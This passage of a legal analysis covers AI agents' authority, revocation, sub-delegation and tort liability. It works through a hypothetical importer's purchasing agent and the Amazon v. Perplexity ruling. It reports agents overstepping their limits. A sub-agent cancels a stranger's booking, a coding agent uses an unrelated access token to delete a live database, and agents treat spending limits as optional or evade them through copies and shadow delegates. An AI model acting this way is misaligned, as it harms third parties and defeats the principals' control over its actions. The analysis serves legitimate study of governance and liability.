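The importer is the strongest candidate for the user. The order was for its business, it would receive the components, and it had paid for two similar orders from the same supplier. The Singapore firm controlled the sub-agent more directly, but it looks more like the provider of a tool than the buyer. The importer can object that it never chose the sub-agent and may not have known of it. Article 7 does not require the user to know each step that follows from its use of a system, but a court could still find that the step to another company's software was too large for the order to count as the importer's act. If the court decided that the Singapore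 firm was the user, then to bind the importer, the supplier would have to prove under agency law that the firm was acting for it.

If the order is the importer's, it remains so even though it exceeded the spending limit. The importer would then turn to Article 8 but would probably meet neither of its conditions. Two orders above the limit had already gone through, so the importer could reasonably have expected a third. The sub-agent's involvement does not help the importer much, because Article 8 concerns the system's output, not its internal operations. The importer may not have expected a Singapore system to take part, but it was familiar with oversized orders for components.

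On the second condition, the facts that support the supplier's claim of apparent authority also suggest that the supplier had no reason to think the order was unexpected. Whether the importer expected the order would have been a closer question for the first oversized order, but the importer would still have lost because the supplier did not know about the limit.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In August 2026 a US appeals court had to decide whose act it was when an AI agent shopped on Amazon. The case was about computer access, not the validity of a purchase. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a text label to the Assistant's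 traffic that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A private claimant must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the district court thought Amazon's refusal was decisive even if its customers had given permission.

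The appeal depended on how the Comet browser works. It runs on the user's computer. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser then sends requests to Amazon. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's directly.

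On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Accessing a computer means entering it, and the court concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The California claim was likely to fail for the same reason, although the California statute also covers a person who causes access.

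The tool rule alone did not decide the case, because the statutory definition of a person that the court quoted includes companies, so Perplexity could have been the one using the tool. The route the messages took separated the user from Perplexity. The court distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI-assisted browser. Courts read unclear criminal statutes narrowly under the rule of lenity.

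The decision is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs). A developer that exercised more control over its agent, or whose servers contacted the website directly, might get a different ruling. The court also assessed only Amazon's chances of success and did not decide the claims, which HaystackID notes are continuing in the district court. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban on 10 September.

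### Whether a platform may refuse a customer's agent

The Amazon ruling does not give customers a right to send an AI agent wherever they can go themselves. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in *Power Ventures* that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords. The court in the Amazon case left that holding in place by finding that Perplexity had not accessed the site. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

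Amazon has since relied on those terms. It began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, on 20 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions they had accepted. Amazon compares AI agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

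The day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers do. The August ruling depended on what those servers do, so proof of such an error could matter a great deal.

The customer's strongest interest is choice. A customer may want help comparing prices from software that the shop does not control, and the Ninth Circuit thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's interpretation of the statute, regards the user as the tool's operator. The platform also has interests, including security and knowing whom it is dealing with, but Amazon's evidence on these points did not persuade the court. For example, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not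 choose the best product or price, which the court found too abstract to justify an injunction.

Platforms can require AI agents to identify themselves without claiming a right to refuse them, but the two are hard to separate in practice. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so a developer whose agent might be blocked has a reason to disguise it. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and limited the grounds on which platforms could refuse them would remove some of that incentive. It would also force businesses to deal with software they distrust, which is a substantial demand on a bank protecting customers' accounts.

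For now, contract law gives platforms considerable power. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, won an important ruling under the federal hacking statute. But Ropes & Gray notes that a district court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Customers may bear some of this risk. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the decision alongside McCarthy, asks what it means for Perplexity's users if they are the ones accessing Amazon. A user who is responsible for the access may also be responsible for breaking Amazon's terms. The importer could face the same risk if its agent ordered through a supplier's website that banned automated buyers.

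### Why attribution does not settle fault

A court can attribute an act to one person and hold someone else liable for its effects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about AI screening of job applicants, the claimant alleged discrimination in more than 100 applications to different employers. The employers used the software, but the claim against Workday went ahead because they had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional work of rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

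*Mobley* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* are consistent, even though the software supplier faced a claim in *Mobley* and probably escaped one in *Amazon*. Neither court treated the software as a person. The outcome depended on who had carried out part of the hiring under the discrimination statutes in *Mobley*, and on who had entered a computer under the hacking statute in *Amazon*. The answer under one statute is therefore weak evidence of the answer under another.

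A claim for carelessness also requires more than attribution. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's, but it awarded damages only after finding that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the answer accurate.

The same gap affects the cancelled cargo booking. Article 7 covers ending contracts as well as forming them, so it could help the stranger. Because the stranger never used the sub-agent, the carrier would struggle to treat the cancellation as the stranger's own act unless its terms made customers responsible for anyone who had their booking details. If the Singapore firm's servers contacted the carrier's system directly, the firm also lacks the fact that helped Perplexity. But the stranger still needs a ground, such as negligence, for holding somebody liable for the €400,000. A court could attribute the cancellation to the importer and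 still find that the importer, which had never heard of the sub-agent, had taken reasonable care.

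## Duration, revocation and sub-delegation

The importer's grant of authority had ten months left when the sub-agent placed the €65,000 order. But authority can end before its stated end date, even if the principal says nothing, and a supplier who doesn't know it has ended may still be able to enforce orders placed afterwards.

### How authority ends

Suppose the importer had hired a human buyer for the same 24 months. The buyer's authority would end on the agreed date, or earlier if the job was finished. Utah Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024) lists completion of the purpose as one of the events that end a *power of attorney*, a written grant of authority to act for someone else. For example, a buyer told to buy one machine has no authority to buy a second.

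The importer could also revoke the buyer's authority in month 15, even if it had promised the full 24 months. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a principal can revoke despite any such agreement, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. The importer might still owe compensation for ending the contract early. The main exception protects people who hold a power as security, such as a lender who may sell pledged goods if the borrower doesn't pay. The Dutch Civil Code, as printed in the official gazette, Staatsblad (1991), similarly allows an irrevocable power only if it serves the interest of the agent or a third party. The importer's grant serves only the importer, so the importer can always withdraw it.

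Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer wants the agent to act. If the importer closes the production line that uses the components, a buyer who hears of the closure should stop ordering, even though nobody has withdrawn the instruction.

Death, incapacity and insolvency can end authority too. Under the Dutch code, a power ends if the principal goes bankrupt, and also if the agent does, unless the parties agreed otherwise. If the Irish company were the importer's agent in law and went bankrupt, its authority would normally end, but its software could keep ordering parts until somebody closed the account.

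A former agent may keep some authority to act in emergencies. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, part of an intergovernmental institute's contract principles, gives the example of an agent who buys perishable goods and then learns that the principal has died. The agent may still resell the goods or put them in a warehouse.

### Suppliers who have not heard

Apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, for as long as a third party can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Under the UNIDROIT principles, the end of an agent's authority has no effect on a third party who neither knew nor ought to have known of it. In one illustration, a retailer keeps placing orders through a sales representative whose authority ended when the principal went bankrupt. Official publicity about the bankruptcy does not by itself defeat the retailer's orders.

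According to *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, an older American treatise, when an agent's authority ends, the principal must directly notify people who have already dealt with the agent. A published announcement is enough for people who only know of the agency.

The Dutch code protects third parties in a similar way, with exceptions. For example, a principal can rely on the end of a power against a third party who knew of the power only from the agent's own statements. A principal who fears that a former agent will keep using the power can ask a court to specify a form of publication effective against everyone. A former agent who continues to act must compensate a third party who didn't know that the power had ended, unless the agent neither knew nor should have known that it had.

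The UNIDROIT rule also covers reductions in authority. If the importer had told its suppliers about the €20,000 limit and then lowered it to €10,000 without telling them, they could probably still enforce an order for €15,000.

### Authority that outlasts the principal's capacity

A principal's loss of mental capacity traditionally ended the agent's authority, often just when the principal most needed help. American legislatures responded with the *durable power of attorney*, which continues after the principal loses capacity or takes effect at that point. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model statute for US states, makes every power durable unless the document provides otherwise. Its definition of incapacity includes mentally capable people who cannot manage their affairs because they are missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return.

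Dutch law reaches much the same result in a different way. Law & More's *Power of attorney (volmacht)* explains that loss of mental capacity alone does not end a power, though a court's guardianship order does. Many Dutch people sign a *levenstestament*, a power of attorney for when they can no longer manage their own affairs. Stelma-Roorda's *Continuing powers of attorney* (2023) describes countries across Europe looking for instruments like this.

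These powers are risky because the one person who could correct the agent can no longer do so. The uniform act therefore imposes minimum duties on the agent and lets a list of people ask a court to review the agent's conduct. It also requires express wording for powers that could drain the principal's property. A Dutch principal can also appoint a supervisor or require a second signature for large payments.

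The importer cannot use the uniform act for its AI agent, since the act requires the principal to be an individual and the agent to be a person. The act's safeguards would also be hard to apply to an AI agent. Suppose a shopkeeper falls into a coma while an AI agent is restocking the shop. If the shopkeeper's sister holds a durable power of attorney, she can lower the agent's limits or shut it off, and a court can remove her if she neglects the job. Without someone in her position, the purchases continue under the shopkeeper's last instructions.

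### When the AI agent changes

A software update is not among the events usually said to end authority. If the US developer replaces the model in month 8 and a court regards the AI agent as the importer's tool, the update resembles a repair to a machine, and the agent's orders remain the importer's acts.

The answer is less obvious if the court compares the AI agent to a human buyer. A buyer keeps their authority after a training course but does not pass it on to a replacement, and a new model could be compared to either the retrained buyer or the replacement. If authority survives every update, the importer may be relying on a system it has never tried, but if every update ends authority, a minor correction could invalidate the grant without anyone noticing. Suppliers could probably enforce their orders in either case, because the account and the messages would look the same to them. The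 importer would do better to settle the question with the Irish company in advance, by requiring notice of any change of model and a lower limit until the new one has passed a trial.

After two orders over the €20,000 limit go through, an AI agent that remembers them may treat the limit as optional. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, use the term *autonomy creep* for how an agent's scope can expand through default settings, remembered permissions or fewer requests for approval. The importer can guard against this by keeping the limit in a payment control that the agent's memory cannot alter, and by requiring a named employee to approve any increase.

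An AI agent's memory and access to records could also make the rule about changed circumstances more demanding. A human buyer cannot act on a closure they never heard about, but an AI agent with access to the importer's email may have the announcement in its records and still not connect it with next week's order. If a court applied the human standard, it might find that the agent should have stopped, though this would not help the importer against a supplier who knew nothing of the closure.

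### Whether the principal can still intervene

Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that a system should check, at the moment of each action, whether the person behind the delegation can still authorise, redirect or revoke it. They call this *subject agency state* and divide it into five conditions:

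| Condition of the principal | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Normal: present and reachable | The agent follows current instructions and accepts new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | Earlier instructions remain in force |
| Impaired | The agent takes only actions approved in advance for this situation and does not treat new instructions as authoritative |
| Unresponsive | Authority passes to someone the principal chose beforehand |
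| Permanently incapacitated | A legal instrument, such as a durable power, takes full effect |

The check applies to every human in a chain of delegation. In a company, it could detect that the only employee with the password to stop the purchasing agent has resigned.

Bucci and colleagues propose inferring a person's condition from signs such as presence, responsiveness and changes in behaviour. They leave open who has the authority to make that judgment, which seems the hardest part of the proposal. A system that wrongly classified its principal as impaired might ignore an order to stop. It would be safer to let the principal stop the agent or narrow its authority whatever their condition, and to restrict only instructions that expand what the agent may do. Continuously observing the principal's behaviour would also clearly reduce their privacy.

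The draft does not cover changes in the agent itself, which it treats as a separate, unsolved problem. A system could therefore confirm that the importer's manager was at her desk but fail to detect that the agent's model had changed overnight.

When a system cannot complete the check, Bucci and colleagues want it to refuse the action unless somebody has justified a different default. This seems right for the importer, because late components usually cost less than unwanted ones. A hospital that uses an AI agent to reorder oxygen might reasonably choose to let the order go through.

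### When nobody is watching

People use AI agents partly so that they can stop supervising each step. Shi and DiFranzo examined how public documents describe what replaces that supervision. They collected 63 items published since 2020 about systems in which AI agents act. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder recorded how clearly each item described a series of controls.

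| What the documents describe | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits of its authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before an important action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
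| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(The coder judged the checkpoint, independent check and repair controls not applicable to one item each.)

Most items mentioned human review or error handling, which explains the many partial scores. Few specified when the review took place or which effects someone could reverse. A retry feature did not count as repair, because retrying a task does not restore a cancelled booking.

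People who are affected by an agent but never delegated anything to it fared worst. Thirty items clearly acknowledged that agents affect such people, but the documents rarely provided for telling them about an action, giving them a reference number for it or letting them contest it. The only clear example of a right to challenge came from general work on AI design and did not describe a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete record of a changed booking while the traveller who lost it has no way to find that record. The stranger in Singapore is in this position.

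The study does not establish how many AI agents in use lack these controls. Its sample favoured documents with technical detail, no second coder checked the scores, and there is little reason for a research paper about an agent's abilities to describe a complaints procedure. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish, though a complaints procedure that the public cannot find is of little use to an outsider. But the 17 items that were not research papers did little better. One clearly described a way to challenge an action, and none clearly described a way to repair one.

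Asking a person to approve every action would not solve the problem, because people soon start approving requests without reading them. Shi and DiFranzo would require approval only before an action that is hard to reverse or affects someone outside the delegation. Under that rule, the importer's sub-agent would have had to ask before it cancelled the stranger's booking, but not before many of its harmless steps.

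### Handing work to another agent

In most countries an agent may not pass on authority without permission, according to *Ch.2 Formation and authority of agents, s.2*, a commentary on the UNIDROIT principles. The usual reason is that the principal placed confidence in a particular agent. For example, an importer that chose a buyer for her judgment has not agreed to let someone else buy on its behalf.

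Agents still need help with ordinary tasks, so the law makes exceptions. Under the Dutch code, unless the parties agreed otherwise, an agent may pass on authority in three situations:

- the nature of the work requires it or custom allows it,
- the principal's interests require it and the principal cannot make arrangements, or
- the authority concerns property outside the agent's home country.

The UNIDROIT principles are more permissive. If the principal has not addressed sub-delegation, an agent may appoint a sub-agent for acts that the agent could not reasonably be expected to perform personally. UNIDROIT gives the example of a Chinese museum that asks a London art dealer to buy a particular piece of Greek pottery at an auction in Germany. The dealer may appoint someone in Germany to bid for it. If the museum instead relies on the dealer to choose the best piece, the dealer should attend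 the auction, though someone else may ship the purchase.

Even a properly appointed sub-agent binds the principal only within both the authority the principal gave the agent and the authority the agent gave the sub-agent. If the dealer may spend £50,000 but tells the German bidder to stop at £30,000, the bidder has actual authority to bid only up to £30,000.

Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. A replacement takes over the agent's position and deals with the principal directly, so the original agent is normally not responsible for what the replacement does. A contract can make it hard to tell which one has been appointed. If the Singapore firm is a sub-agent, the importer can hold the Irish company responsible for the firm's conduct, assuming the Irish company is itself an agent in law.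 If the importer's software accepted terms that made the Singapore firm the importer's direct agent, the importer may have to pursue the firm in Singapore.

### Copies and agents that create agents

These rules assume that someone appoints an identifiable person. An AI agent may instead split a task among 20 copies of itself, which disappear when the work is done. Blycha and colleagues treat each copy, and each agent created by another agent, as an AI agent in its own right, and consider the chain of command among them unresolved.

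A copy running on the Irish company's computers, under its control, does not obviously involve sub-delegation in law, because no new person has received authority. It looks more like one company running the same program twice. But when the purchasing agent engages the Singapore firm's agent, another company gains influence over what happens to the importer's money. Whether a new person has entered the arrangement seems to matter more than the number of programs.

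Copies of an agent can still exceed a spending limit unless they share a count of what they have spent. If two copies each keep their own count against the €200,000 quarterly limit, together they can spend €400,000 while each reports that it has complied. The importer granted €200,000 in total, so the excess is unauthorised, but a supplier dealing with one copy cannot see what the other has spent.

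When one agent passes authority to another, it should only narrow that authority. Bucci and colleagues call this *attenuation* and want systems to enforce it at each step. They also warn against banning sub-delegation, because agents that cannot pass on limited authority tend to share their full passwords instead. But attenuation alone does not make a sub-delegation permissible. Bucci and colleagues call a tool or sub-agent a *shadow delegate* if it stays within the first agent's technical limits but the principal never allowed the first agent to use it. When an agent uses one, the records may show only that the authorised agent was active.

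Instructions can also lose their meaning as agents pass them on. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that carry out any request that does not break an explicit safety rule. In a chain of such agents, a small misunderstanding is passed on unquestioned. For example, "The parts are needed by Friday" can become "obtain space on Thursday's ship", and then "free up space on Thursday's ship". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permissible request has become ambiguous enough to query or refer to a human.

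### Did the grant allow the Singapore sub-agent?

The importer's grant does not mention sub-agents. If the Irish company only supplied software, the rules on sub-delegation do not apply directly, and a court would have to decide whether to apply them by analogy. If the company agreed to buy on the importer's behalf, it needed authority to involve the Singapore firm.

Under Dutch law, the Irish company would struggle to show that the work required a sub-agent, because its own software had ordered from the same supplier before. It could argue that AI agents now customarily engage other AI agents, but it would need evidence of that custom in the components trade. The emergency exception would also fail if the importer could have answered an email.

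The exception for property abroad is more promising for the Irish company, because the components were in Vietnam and the company is in Ireland. The article does not expressly require that the agent need local help, but a court might hesitate to apply the exception to software that can order from Vietnam as easily as from Dublin, especially when the sub-agent's operator is in Singapore.

The UNIDROIT approach would treat the two tasks differently. Arranging freight through Singapore resembles the art dealer's use of a German shipper, so the purchasing agent could probably delegate it. Deciding whether to commit the importer to €65,000 is closer to choosing the pottery, because the importer set up its own purchasing agent, with its own limits, to make that kind of decision.

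Whichever approach a court took, the sub-agent could not receive more authority than the purchasing agent had. It could not spend more than €20,000 on an order or act after month 24. If the purchasing agent had already spent €190,000 in the quarter, the two agents had only €10,000 left between them. The €65,000 order was therefore outside the sub-agent's actual authority, even if the sub-agent was validly appointed. The supplier would have to rely on apparent authority, ratification or a rule that attributes automated orders to their user. The grant could not cover the cancellation, because the importer had no right to cancel.

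### Revoking the authority in month 15

Suppose the importer discovers the €65,000 order in month 15 and decides to end the whole arrangement. The importer must notify the Irish company, and somebody must stop the purchasing agent and every copy of it. It is not enough for the importer to change its own records or tell its staff to stop using the agent.

The Singapore firm also needs notice. Under India's Contract Act of 1872, for example, when an agent's authority ends, so does a sub-agent's, subject to the rules on notice. But a sub-agent that has not received the notice can keep placing orders. The Irish company and the Singapore firm can each pass the notice on only if they know which agents their own software engaged. If the sub-agent engaged a freight-booking agent that left no record, nobody may know where to send the notice. Blycha and colleagues also cite an October 2026 report by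 Anthropic on models that may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy beyond its deployer's control might receive the notice and keep running.

The importer should write directly to the Vietnamese supplier and to every other supplier that has dealt with the agent. Otherwise, a supplier that receives an order the next day through the usual account may still be able to enforce it. The importer should also tell its bank to refuse payments from the agent, though a blocked payment does not cancel a binding order.

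The sub-agent will place some orders after the revocation but before learning of it. If the importer notifies the Irish company at 9:00 and the sub-agent checks for changes once an hour, the sub-agent may place an order at 9:40. Bucci and colleagues accept that such races are unavoidable, but want the system that executes an order to check the current state of the authority first. Short expiry periods would further limit the damage. If the sub-agent's authority lapsed every evening unless the purchasing agent renewed it, a lost message would lead to at most a day of unwanted orders.

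Finally, the importer has to decide what happens to unfinished work. An order validly placed before revocation remains binding, and the components may already be at sea. UNIDROIT's emergency rule would let a former agent take steps necessary to protect the importer from harm, but leaving that discretion to the software would be dangerous, because it has just cancelled a stranger's booking to speed up a delivery. It would be safer to have an employee finish the work, with a list of shipments to receive and orders to cancel.

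## Liability when an AI agent causes harm

The sub-agent's cancellation cost the stranger in Singapore €400,000. The stranger's simplest claim may be against the carrier, which acted on a cancellation its customer never made, but carriers' standard terms often exclude compensation for a missed sailing. To recover from anyone else, the stranger would have to sue in tort, which doesn't require a contract with the defendant. The four possible defendants are the importer, the Irish company that sold the purchasing agent, the US developer of its model, and the Singapore firm that operated the sub-agent.

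Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that the person who suffers a loss bears it by default, which is the most basic rule of tort law and easy to overlook. The stranger therefore bears the whole €400,000 unless they can prove every element of at least one of these theories.

| Theory | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused a loss that the law compensates | That the defendant meant any harm |
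| Vicarious liability | Another person committed a tort, and had a close enough relationship with the defendant, usually employment, in the course of which the tort took place | That the defendant did anything wrong |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused injury or damage of a kind the rules cover | In most cases, that the manufacturer was careless |
| Strict liability for an activity | The defendant carried on an unusually dangerous activity, such as blasting, which caused the harm | Carelessness or a defect |

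### Who was careless?

Negligence is the most flexible of these theories. The California Legislature summarises the state's version as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. The stranger would only have to explain what a reasonable company would have done in the defendant's place, not how the software reached its decision.

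The Singapore firm is the most promising defendant because it ran the sub-agent and probably controlled its access to the carrier's booking system. A careful operator might have prevented the sub-agent from changing other people's bookings, or required an employee to approve each cancellation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners have published guidance urging organisations to give AI agents as little access as their work requires, keep logs and supervise them. The guidance does not bind a Singapore court, but the stranger could use it as evidence that such precautions were well known.

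An accident in April 2026 suggests how a liability claim over an AI agent might work. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. This took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. Somebody suing over an accident like this can ask why the agent had access to the token, without needing to know why it broke its rules.

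The claim against the Irish company is weaker but plausible. The company sold a purchasing agent that could engage other companies' agents, and the stranger could argue that it should have vetted those agents or blocked the purchasing agent from engaging them.

The importer did little that was careless towards the stranger. It overlooked two oversized orders, and if it had shut the agent down after the second, nobody would have cancelled the booking. But courts usually ask whether the harm was the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. Ignoring a spending limit creates a risk of overspending, which is a different kind of harm from the loss of someone else's cargo space.

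The US developer is even further removed from the harm. Its model ran the purchasing agent, but the sub-agent may have used a different company's model. The claim against the developer would be stronger if the logs showed that the purchasing agent had told the sub-agent to free up space on the ship, and if the developer's own tests had shown that its model gave such instructions.

### When the only loss is money

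Even a clearly careless defendant may owe the stranger nothing, because the stranger was not hurt and had no property damaged. Lawyers call such a loss *pure economic loss*, and many courts restrict claims for it. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The US Supreme Court refused to make the dry dock pay that company. Courts restrict these claims partly because a single careless act can cost a huge number of people money. In 2019 California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area.

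The answer depends heavily on the country:

- Singapore has no blanket bar. Since *Spandeck* (2007), its courts have asked whether the loss was foreseeable, whether the parties were in a close enough relationship, and whether any reason of policy weighs against a duty of care.
- Dutch law has no general bar either, but the rule that the defendant broke must be one meant to protect against the loss in question.
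- Ireland's Supreme Court, in *Glencar* (2002), left open how far claims for such losses can go.

The stranger has a better argument than the Californian businesses because the sub-agent's act affected one identifiable booking rather than an open-ended group. But the stranger had never dealt with any of the defendants or relied on them, which makes a close relationship harder to prove. The claim would be easier if the missed sailing had caused a container of fruit to rot, because that would be damage to property.

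Common-law courts are much readier to compensate financial loss when somebody causes it deliberately and by unlawful means. A human freight clerk who impersonated the stranger to cancel the booking and get the space, for example, would probably be liable. The sub-agent cancelled the booking for the same reason, but courts do not recognise software as having intentions, and nobody at the Singapore firm knew what it was doing. The stranger therefore has to rely on negligence, where the restrictions on recovering pure economic loss are strongest.

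### Answering for somebody else's wrong

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. The Singapore firm's sub-agent was doing the firm's work, but the claimant must prove that somebody committed a tort, and software is not a person who can commit one. Baker McKenzie suggests that these rules point towards holding the company behind an AI agent responsible, while Herbosch regards the whole discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents as misplaced.

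The theory still applies to the people involved. If an engineer at the Singapore firm carelessly gave the sub-agent access to every customer's bookings, the firm is liable for the engineer's mistake.

It is harder to hold the importer liable this way. At common law, a business is not normally vicariously liable for independent contractors, which the Irish company and the Singapore firm appear to be. The Dutch Civil Code can make a business liable for the fault of a contractor that carries out part of the business's own activities, but Dutch courts apply that rule narrowly, mainly where the two look like a single enterprise from outside. The stranger would struggle to show this, having heard of neither company before the cancellation.

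### Defective products

American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question by defining a covered product as an AI system, according to the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that developers could face claims under the bill for defective design or failure to warn. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask the court to dismiss them if the developer was available and solvent.

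The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Claimants sue under the national statute. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Products sold earlier remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software.

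Under the new directive, a court judging whether an AI agent is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise later from software updates under its control. The Irish company would probably count as the manufacturer of the purchasing agent, and the US developer might be liable as the maker of a defective component.

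The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant's evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

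None of this helps the stranger, because the directive compensates individuals, not companies, and covers only death, injury, property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and according to its preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability. A homeowner whose AI agent turned off the heating and let the pipes burst would have a much better claim.

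The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 after finding no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered a wider range of losses because it dealt with fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. But the directive would not have created a right to compensation for financial loss where national law had none.

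### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the stranger would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but courts have little reason to treat buying components as unusually dangerous, the way they treat blasting. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, wants legislatures to apply the rule for ultra-hazardous activities to the developers of the most powerful AI systems. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design and training. But its proposal covers only catastrophic harm and would not apply to a €400,000 freight dispute.

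A separate model bill for US states, from the Future of Life Institute, relies on product liability. It would make developers of advanced models liable as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise *joint and several liability* along the supply chain, which lets a claimant collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. This would help a claimant facing an Irish company with €100,000 and a much richer US developer.

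Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has drafted a broader measure, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

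Herbosch's economic analysis helps explain the appeal of strict liability. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under a negligence rule, it can stop once it has met the required standard of care, and victims bear the remaining losses. Negligence also does little to limit how much of an activity a company carries on. For example, if a firm runs a million AI agents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a €400,000 loss despite reasonable precautions, the agents will cause an average loss of €400,000 a day. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays none of it.

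Negligence has an advantage when victims can also take precautions, because it gives them a reason to do so. The importer, for example, could have watched its agent more closely. Herbosch finds the argument for shifting losses to developers and deployers strongest when victims, like the stranger, could do nothing about a system they did not know existed. But he adds that a developer that pays for all the harm may supply fewer useful systems than society would want, because it cannot charge everyone who benefits, such as people who avoid accidents because of its AI agent.

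### Blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants from asserting as a defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The statute, in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant.

The statute is worded generally enough that it would cover the US developer if the stranger sued it under California law, though its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had a different sort of harm in mind. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

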